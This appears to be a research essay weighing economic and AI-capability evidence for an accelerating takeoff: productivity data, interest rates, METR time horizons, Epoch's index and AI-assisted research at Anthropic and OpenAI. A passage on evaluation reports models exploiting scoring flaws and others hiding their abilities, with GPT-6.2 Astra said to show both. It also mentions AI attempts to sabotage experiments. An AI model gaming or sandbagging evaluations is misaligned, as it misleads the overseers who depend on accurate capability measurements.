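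Revisions add to the uncertainty. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of productivity growth in the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% in one revision, after finding that people had worked fewer hours than it first thought. The Tribune reports that it also raised its estimate of growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%. A difference of half a point is therefore hard to judge until the revisions are in.

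Income shares are moving faster. Labour received 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, leaving 47% for everything else. If that remainder grew by 0.47 points a year, the rate Nordhaus extrapolated, it would reach 80% in about 2097, so a decade of AI progress has barely changed his date. Reaching 80% within thirty years would require a rise of 1.1 points a year, which is a useful threshold to watch. But higher profits from weaker competition would also lower labour's share, without indicating better technology. Hourly pay after inflation rose only 1.0% over the year, whereas in Nordhaus's model its growth should be speeding up.

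The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 indicators, including three of Nordhaus's. In June 2026 it rated two of the 12 as strong evidence for a takeoff, three as mild evidence and seven as neutral. The two strong ones were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets.

The lab fits a trend to each series up to 2019, simulates how the series might have varied around its 2010 level, and calls a reading strong if it exceeds 95% of the simulations. Because the lab compares readings with the 2010 level and not with a continuation of the trend, a series that keeps rising as it always has can be rated strong. The lab chose this deliberately, since a share that rises for long enough eventually approaches 100%. But a steady rise that began before modern AI is not evidence that AI has changed anything. The measures of output and productivity growth, which would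 show a change of pace directly, were all rated neutral.

Another of the lab's indicators may give earlier warning. It measures the share of spending on a product that goes to capital rather than labour, counted across the whole supply chain. If that share reached 100% for electronics, machines would be making machines without human work, even if most of the economy still depended on people. So far the electronics share is flat or falling slightly.

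### An investment boom without better technology

Output per hour can rise just because each worker has more equipment. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output grew 2.6% in 2025, capital 2.7% and skill-adjusted labour 1.1%. Capital and labour together grew 1.7%, which left 0.8% for total factor productivity after rounding. Of the 2.2% growth in output per hour, nearly 0.9 percentage points came from extra capital per hour and between 0.4 and 0.5 from a more skilled workforce. Total factor productivity growth had slowed for two years in a row, during one of the largest technology investment booms in history.

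Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to raise their capital spending by 77% in 2026, from $410 billion to $725 billion (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Much of this spending is on AI data centres, though the total also includes Amazon's warehouses. The increase equals about 1% of American GDP, but it adds less than that to American growth because the companies spend part of it abroad and import many of the chips, and GDP excludes imports.

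ColoradoBiz's *US third quarter productivity growth unrevised* cites economists who think AI investment is raising output while hiring slows, which together lift output per hour. Investment must rise every year to keep adding to growth. If the four companies spent $725 billion every year from now on, output would stay high but the boost to growth would end. Spending on data centres is therefore better evidence of what companies expect from AI than of what AI has done. The data would support the accelerating path only if total factor productivity grew faster after the new equipment came into use.

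### Reorganisation before results

A new technology may also lower measured productivity before raising it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology have to redesign their work, train staff and develop new products. Much of this investment is not recorded as investment in the accounts.

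If ten of a firm's hundred employees stop serving customers and spend two years reorganising the business around AI, and its sales fall by 10% while its hours stay the same, its measured productivity also falls by 10%. When all hundred return to serving customers with better methods, productivity rises above its old level. The statistics understate productivity during the reorganisation because they don't count that work as investment. They then overstate productivity growth because the returns on that work appear as a sudden gain in efficiency.

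Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting hidden investment related to computers and software would raise the 2017 level of total factor productivity by 15.9%. If that gap had built up over thirty years, official growth would have been too low by about half a percentage point a year. That is large compared with the 1% that Nordhaus found, but much too small to hide growth rising toward 20%.

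The J-curve is a good reason not to expect AI to show up much in the productivity figures yet. It explains delayed gains better than gains that never appear, because unmeasured investment distorts productivity growth only while its share of output is changing. Half-empty data centres can similarly lower measured total factor productivity temporarily, because they count as capital but produce little until customers fill them.

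### What the statistics miss

Statisticians might also miss improvements in products. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that Silicon Valley was producing an explosion of productivity that nobody knew how to measure. For example, official price statistics in 2016 did not explicitly adjust for improvements in mobile phones, such as better cameras.

Nordhaus replied that most of the unmeasured improvement in information technology should appear in the productivity of the businesses that use it, since businesses bought 77% of it in 2002. If an airline's computers were much better than the statistics showed, the airline would carry more passengers with the same recorded inputs, and its measured productivity would rise. He compared industries' productivity growth over 1987–2000 and 2000–2014 and found no general acceleration. Total factor productivity grew slightly faster in air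 transport in the later period, but its growth in computers and electronics slowed from 11% to 4.5% a year.

No such check exists for consumer purchases of these products, which came to about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus supposed that productivity in these products grew 10% a year faster than the statistics showed, which he thought was surely an upper limit. He wrote that the error in total growth would then be 0.025 percentage points a year, but 2.5% of 10% is 0.25 points. That would be a quarter of the growth in total factor productivity between 2000 and 2014, so the error would be less negligible than he thought. Services such as web search and chatbots may add to the error because most of them are free. If the error grew because AI's main benefits were free to consumers, it could hide the start of an acceleration.

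### A break after flat data

In Nordhaus's model, capital gradually takes over from labour, so there would be decades of warning. Growth might instead stay steady until machines can do some crucial set of tasks, as in Kendiukhov's threshold model. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) offers an economic reason to expect this. Output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for 150 years, but growth in world output sped up enormously over 10,000 years.

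Davidson explains both facts by asking which inputs build up as output rises. For most of history, labour, capital and technology all built up this way, as in Kremer's theory, but labour stopped doing so once richer families had fewer children. AI that could replace workers would let labour build up again, because firms could use output to build machines that do the work. On this account, the last 150 years are little guide to an economy with such AI, because labour could not build up in that period.

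A participant in the *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* discussion argued that periods of fast acceleration tend to follow one another, as do periods of stagnation. After some forty years of relative stagnation, he expected more of it, and would add at least 20 to 40 years to the singularity dates from models such as Roodman's. On economic evidence alone, he put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below one half, but he still thought an early one was possible. This seems a fair reading of Nordhaus's results, which are good evidence against an acceleration already under way in 2014 but much weaker evidence about what later machines might do.

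### Interest rates as a forecast

Financial markets could react before productivity does, because prices depend on what investors expect. In a 2023 essay, later developed into a paper, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that anyone expecting explosive growth should also expect high real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who think they will soon be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. If people instead expect AI to kill everyone, saving is pointless, so rates should rise as well.

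The standard equation for the real interest rate is r = ρ + θg, where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 20% adds 18 points to the interest rate. Better technology also raises the return on capital, so borrowers will pay more for funds, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Nordhaus wrote that interest rates would fall to zero near a singularity, but this conflicts with his model, in which each unit of capital produces more and more.

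Chow and his co-authors supported the argument with data from several countries, in which higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates. They concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. They argued that interest rates are a better guide to such expectations than share prices, because faster growth raises companies' future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them.

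American ten-year bonds that protect investors against inflation yielded over 4% in early 2000, about −1% in 2021 and about 2% in 2025. The rise since 2021 was large, but it coincided with a surge of inflation and the central bank's response to it. The lab rated the ten-year rate neutral in June 2026, describing it as high but not clearly outside its historical range. The peak in 2000 came during the internet boom, when many investors expected a lasting acceleration. If those expectations helped to raise yields, then yields do respond to what investors expect, even when, as in 2000, they are wrong.

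*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examined American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means investors either lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. Neither fits the idea that each release brought investors closer to expecting a singularity, though there were few releases and other news also moves bond prices.

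Low interest rates are weaker evidence about small probabilities of rapid growth than they seem. Investors might, for example, expect twenty years of 2% growth, possibly followed by ten years of 20% growth.

| Chance of explosive growth after year 20 | Rise in the thirty-year real rate | Rise in the ten-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 points | None |
| 50% | 1.8 points | None |
| 10% | 0.3 points | None |

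The effect shrinks faster than the probability because a bond is most valuable in the futures where its owner stays relatively poor, and those futures largely determine its price. Interest rates would be almost the same whether investors gave explosive growth a 10% chance or no chance. In this simple version, the ten-year rate that the lab tracks cannot respond to anything expected after ten years.

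Fear of AI could even push rates down, because workers who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to save more, as do people who expect most of the gains to go to someone else. Investors may also be wrong. A trader who is sure other investors have underestimated AI can bet on rising long-term rates, but might lose money for a decade before others agree. The winnings would also be of little use to the trader if AI proved fatal.

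Comparing the gap between thirty-year and ten-year real interest rates across several countries would be more informative than looking at the ten-year rate alone. Changes in central-bank policy affect the ten-year rate more, and worries about one government's debt should mostly affect its own bonds. If investors came to expect much faster growth in the 2040s, thirty-year rates should rise well before then in all these countries.

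## Whether AI capabilities are improving faster with each round of models

Bond yields and productivity figures can take years to respond to a new technology. AI models give quicker readings because their developers replace them within months. According to thezvi's review, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and had released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November. If a new round of models arrives every four months, a thirty-year generation will include ninety rounds, compared with thirty yearly productivity figures.

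The changes are also much larger than those in economic statistics. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, and one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. A few years of data are enough to tell these rates apart, even if individual measurements are rough.

Release dates only roughly mark rounds of improvement. Some releases are small revisions of the previous model, companies keep some models private, and successive leading models often come from different companies. A faster pace could come from shorter rounds, larger gains per round, or both.

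### From human working times to a time horizon

The best-known measurement is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the results, explains how METR calculates it:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score.
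2. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the other tasks it relies on estimates.
3. The AI system attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the probability of success as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b). Here t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

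When the task length t equals the horizon h, the predicted success rate p is one half. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h divided by 4^(1/b). In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. This implies that b is about 0.53, a very gentle slope. Even on nine-minute tasks, the curve predicts a success rate of only 92%.

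A time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an AI system can work alone. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. METR also warns that its human completion times reflect those of a newcomer to a project, because the professionals it pays know nothing about the task beforehand.

### How the starting year changes the verdict

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and published doubling times for three overlapping periods. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets where METR reported them.

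| Models released | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks | Growth per year, newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth is faster in the periods that start later, but all three include the same recent models, so comparing them doesn't clearly show whether growth kept accelerating. The next table compares periods that don't overlap. It uses METR's estimates for individual models, so its doubling times are rougher than METR's fitted ones.

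| Stretch | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes | About 220 days |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | 3.5 to 4 minutes | Almost no growth |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 4 minutes to 1 hour | About 91 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 1 hour to 12 hours | About 97 days |

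Average growth is slower in the window that starts in 2023 than in the one that starts in 2024 because the earlier window includes a flat year before the rapid growth. The last two rows show no sign that the doubling time was still shrinking, as it would have to for growth towards a singularity. On this evidence, growth in the time horizon sped up once, around 2024, and then continued at a constant pace.

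The steps between models don't get steadily larger either. Across five of the leading models of 2025 and early 2026, the horizon rose 2.0-fold in 51 days (Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3), 1.8-fold in 113 days (o3 to GPT-5), 1.5-fold in 109 days (GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5) and 2.4-fold in 73 days (Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6). Any of these increases could be far off. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's horizon, for example, ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

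The choice of tasks also affected the trend. With the newer tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the estimates for earlier models and raising those for later ones makes the trend steeper. METR considers the newer set better overall but thinks it measures something slightly different.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which penalizes steep curves. If a system solves most of the tasks, too strong a penalty overstates the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Opus 4.6 dropped from 14.5 hours to about 12, and Opus 4.5 from 5.3 hours to about 4.9, the figure in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. This hardly affects the trend, since taking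 20% off the last horizon in the window that starts in 2024 would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 93.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in the scale between 2 and 30 minutes matters more, because the leading models' horizons passed through it during 2024 and early 2025. Some of the sudden growth in those months may have required little real improvement. But the horizon also doubled every 97 days between one hour and twelve hours, where difficulty does rise with task length. From GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, when horizons were well under 2 minutes, it doubled only about every 270 days. Growth therefore sped up even outside the flat stretch, though some of the speed-up may have come a year later than METR's scale suggests.

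### A single step up in Epoch's index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that the index doesn't depend on one set of tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, describes the method. It models an AI model's success rate on a benchmark as 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply the success rate rises with capability on that benchmark. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' results link the benchmarks they were tested on.

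ECI's zero point is arbitrary, like that of chess ratings, so percentage growth in ECI is meaningless. On any one benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The constant-pace path is therefore a constant number of points gained per year, which means those odds grow exponentially.

The April 2024 break that Ho and colleagues found is also a one-time increase in pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the pace after the break at about 15 points a year, around 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of roughly 8. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

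ECI and the time horizon roughly agree. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The horizon would then double every seven or eight months if ECI rose 8 points a year, and every four months if it rose 15. The rule comes from the same models that METR tested, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

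The next two years should show whether gains are growing, steady or shrinking. From 167 in September 2026, the index would reach 197 by September 2028 if it gained a steady 15 points a year, about 214 if the yearly gain rose by a third each year, and about 184 if the gain fell by a third each year. These differences should be clear even if Epoch revises individual scores by a point or two.

AI's progress in cybersecurity has sped up more recently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months for cyber tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found that the trend had steepened and that the newest models were above it. But hacking is unusually easy to train for, because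 a computer can easily check whether an attack worked. Faster progress there, while ECI rises at a steady rate, suggests that AI's strengths are becoming more uneven, not that all its abilities are accelerating.

### What the tests leave out

METR's tasks are becoming too easy to measure progress among the best models. Of the 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged set as nearly saturated, which means the best models solve almost all of it. Once a model does that, the results can't show whether the next one is slightly or vastly better. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

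*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next major update, came out on 20 November 2026. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Exponential growth on the checkable tasks is again evidence for a constant pace, but one round of judgement tasks is not enough to show a trend.

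Cheating can distort the trend too. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, so METR's staff review suspicious attempts and rescore them. Small scoring errors matter because the fitted curve is shallow. On Opus 4.6's curve, if cheating accounted for 5 percentage points of a 50% success rate, the true horizon would be about a third shorter. Some models also do the opposite and hide what they can do. According to thezvi's review, GPT-6.2 Astra shows signs of both. If either becomes more common, the measured pace of improvement will change even if the actual pace doesn't.

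The required success rate affects the length of a model's time horizon more than how fast the horizon grows. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled about every 133 days and the 80% horizon about every 159, so reliability seemed to lag. Then Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours at 80%, and including it shortens the 80% doubling time to about 130 days. Since adding one model removed the difference, a gap of this size is weak evidence that reliability is improving more slowly.

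AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based estimates suggest. Naam used figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. The tasks that AI completed with 80% success were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after he adjusted for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes long at Google. Estimates based on ECI and METR's results were 33 and 41 times as long. People who know a project well can be up to ten times as fast as METR's newcomers, which would explain much of the gap but not all.

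A constant gap would not affect the doubling time. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is growing, because task lengths at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts implied. But staff choose which tasks to give to AI, and if they hand over harder work as models improve, the success rate can stay low while ability rises. A few months of such data are therefore only weak evidence against the benchmarks' trend, though they are a good reason to doubt the benchmarks' level. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar trends in other fields, including self-driving and computer use, though at very different levels and often with poorer data.

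### A time horizon can become infinite

Ord points out that a time horizon could become infinite, much as a machine's average time between failures could. Suppose an AI system makes errors at a constant rate of λ per hour of human work and any error ruins the task. Its success rate is then e^(−λt), and its 50% horizon is 0.69/λ. If the error rate falls in equal steps from 7% to 4% to 1% per hour, the horizon rises from 10 hours to 17 and then to 69. A further fall of just one percentage point, to zero, makes the horizon infinite.

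An upward bend in the time horizon could therefore come from steady progress towards perfect reliability on one kind of task. Ord notes that a system with an infinite horizon might still lack creativity, or be unable to learn from few examples or keep learning as it works. Other systems might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

Real systems are more complicated than this example. With a constant error rate, the 50% horizon would be about three times as long as the 80% horizon, but for Opus 4.6 it was 14 times as long. METR found that on tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Models therefore fail partly because some tasks are beyond them, so reducing random errors would not be enough to make the horizon infinite.

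### Faster progress or faster-growing inputs

AI could improve faster because developers spend more, even if research becomes no more productive. Epoch AI estimated in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024) that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months makes training 2.8 times as efficient each year. Multiplying this by 4.5, the midpoint of Epoch AI's range, gives growth of about 13-fold a year in effective computing power.

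If ECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective computing power, this 13-fold growth produced about 8 points a year before April 2024. Gaining 15 points a year would require effective computing power to grow more than 100-fold a year. If efficiency kept improving as before, computing power itself would have to grow about 44-fold a year. Public estimates put growth in total training compute far below that, so more computing power of the same kind as before cannot explain the faster rise in ECI.

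A new use of computing power might explain faster improvement in AI capabilities. Around 2024, developers began to put much more of it into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. If the share of training compute spent this way starts at 1% and rises tenfold a year, it reaches its limit of 100% in two years. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. Growth in ECI scores had not slowed by September 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

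Efficiency is also hard to separate from scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gains they could explain between 2012 and 2023 came from the switch to the transformer, a design whose advantage grows with computing power. Some apparent progress in algorithms therefore comes from larger budgets, and would slow if budgets stopped growing.

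Anthropic's AI progress may have sped up again since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of access to the company's data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own capability index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range, which allows for other uncertainties, is 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR noted that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

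This finding depends partly on models the public can't use. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but adding the internal models makes the trend line steeper. Naam objects that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. A company that starts behind can improve at twice the leaders' pace until it catches up, which would fit the steady rise in ECI. If Anthropic keeps up this pace now that it is among the leaders, ECI should start to rise faster too.

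METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the speed-up. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it lasted. That leaves AI's help with research as METR's main explanation. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

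### A forecast that progress would peak in 2024

Jin and colleagues forecast that AI would advance fastest around 2024, which offers a way to test whether progress is slowing. They added three logistic curves, one for each wave of interest in AI since the 1950s, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and mid-2024. The sum fits the number of notable AI systems better than a single exponential does, but it has ten adjustable parameters, and it follows past waves without explaining when a new one should begin.

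Counting systems can hardly test the forecast yet, because its model has the current wave adding about 96 notable systems a year at its peak in 2024 and still about 93 a year in 2026. By 2030 the predicted number falls to about 65 a year, and that drop should be visible.

Their supporting data on research papers allow an earlier check. Their curve implies that the yearly number of papers on language processing fell by about a quarter between 2023 and 2025, but listings on arXiv, the server from which they took the data, grew. Capability also kept improving after 2024. ECI has risen at about the pace it reached that year, and the time horizon of the leading models went from 4 minutes in March 2024 to at least 16 hours two years later. Jin and colleagues could reply that they forecast the number of systems and papers, not what the systems can do. In that case, even a fall in the count by 2030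 would not show that AI itself was improving more slowly.

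## Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI's help is the reason Anthropic's models are improving faster, as METR believes, the change should be visible inside AI companies before it affects the whole field. In this feedback loop, AI takes over research tasks, research speeds up, better models arrive sooner, and those models speed up research again. The loop can break at any step. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, might write a lot of code that nobody needs. Researchers might design experiments sooner but wait longer for computers to run them.

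*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics for tracking this process. Four concern only human oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. The other ten can show how much of the research AI does or how fast AI is improving. The table matches the most useful ones to the steps of the loop and adds a measurement for the last step.

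| Step | Measurement | Sign of stronger feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AI does research tasks | Share of tasks AI can do under supervision, and its success rate by task length | Both rise, including for choosing what to study |
| Research speeds up | Trials comparing people with AI, people without it and AI alone; staff surveys; records of researchers' time | Teams get the same result sooner |
| Better models arrive sooner | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score; length of each round | Efficiency improves faster and rounds get shorter |
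| Better models speed up research again | Extra research effort gained per point of AI capability | The gain per point rises |

Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together. One metric is the share of AI research spending that goes to computing power, which rises when AI replaces researchers but also when a company trains larger models. A fall in the number of researchers at the same time would point to automation.

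### What agents can do

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. This is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human involvement). Over 90% of the work was at level 3 (AI can do large parts of a task under close direction) or above, but none was at level 5.

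*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Anthropic's own product did the grading. The July records may also favour work that staff had already reorganised around agents.

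The rise from 1% to 26% is also a poor measure of how fast AI is improving, because it counts only the tasks that cross a threshold. Suppose the share of a task that AI can do follows a bell curve across tasks. An improvement of about 1.7 standard deviations would raise the percentage of tasks above the threshold from 1% to 26%. A second improvement of the same size would raise it to about 85%, leaving at most 15 points to gain. Steady progress would therefore look like a burst followed by a slowdown.

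In Moravec's model, machines contribute a quarter of the research four years before the singularity. Anthropic's 26% is a different quantity because it counts tasks that people still supervise. Even if Claude finished those tasks instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

In early September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had achieved an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

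In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's time-horizon curve to these rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon thus doubled roughly every five months, which is close to the pace on benchmarks, although it is much shorter than the horizon measured there. The October curve gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, which matches Naam's estimate for OpenAI.

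In September, Naam concluded in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that OpenAI's earlier data showed no clear improvement on real research tasks. The November figures weaken his case but don't settle the question. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers have learned which tasks agents do well and delegate more of those, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same.

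Agents are also much better at some parts of research than others. They succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for running finished models. They may be weakest at coming up with ideas. Researchers on GPT-6 Astra's pre-training, the main stage of training, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One said his main idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later-stage training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

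An independent trial found a similar split. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, since agents that succeeded half the time would still fail both a quarter of the time. Still, this is a better test of research than a benchmark, because the agents could not have seen the answers and the judges knew the subject.

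### Forty-five times as much code

Some of the largest numbers come from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. In the three months to September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Employees' use of Claude, valued at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September.

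METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Part of the reason the gain is not larger is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes 45 times as fast, the whole project becomes less than twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic by June.

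Human attention is scarce too. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. In NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, the company's own researchers caution that more code isn't necessarily better code.

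Researchers can survey people about how much AI improves their productivity, but people judge this badly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly allowed or forbade AI on real programming tasks. Developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but nobody has shown that people have become better at estimating the gain. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

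OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is within the range of 1.4 to 2 that METR found in a survey of technical workers, and well below the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported. The trade was hypothetical, so its agreement with METR's survey is only modest support, but I would trust a figure near 2 more than one near 4.

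### How much of the faster progress comes from AI

In September, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. METR's later estimate of 1.9 is compatible with this finding because its range includes values above and below 2.

Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration could come from greater use of AI in research. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2, so AI would have made overall progress about 1.6 times as fast.

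Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that research itself must have sped up by more than this. AI does not directly supply more chips or data, and extra research brings diminishing returns. If progress rises with the square root of research effort, for example, a 1.6-fold gain in progress requires a 2.6-fold gain in effort. Linch is right about the direction of the effect, but its size depends on METR's 80% figure.

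Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR attached "substantial uncertainty" to that share and that Anthropic had commissioned the report. Anthropic had a commercial reason to want evidence of feedback, because it was about to go public and told investors in its filing that using Claude internally was continuously accelerating its development. METR's independence makes the estimate more credible than a company's own, but Anthropic still decided what others could see.

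### When feedback becomes self-sustaining

A loop can speed up progress without keeping the acceleration going. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating with no further growth in researchers or computing power. They multiply three numbers:

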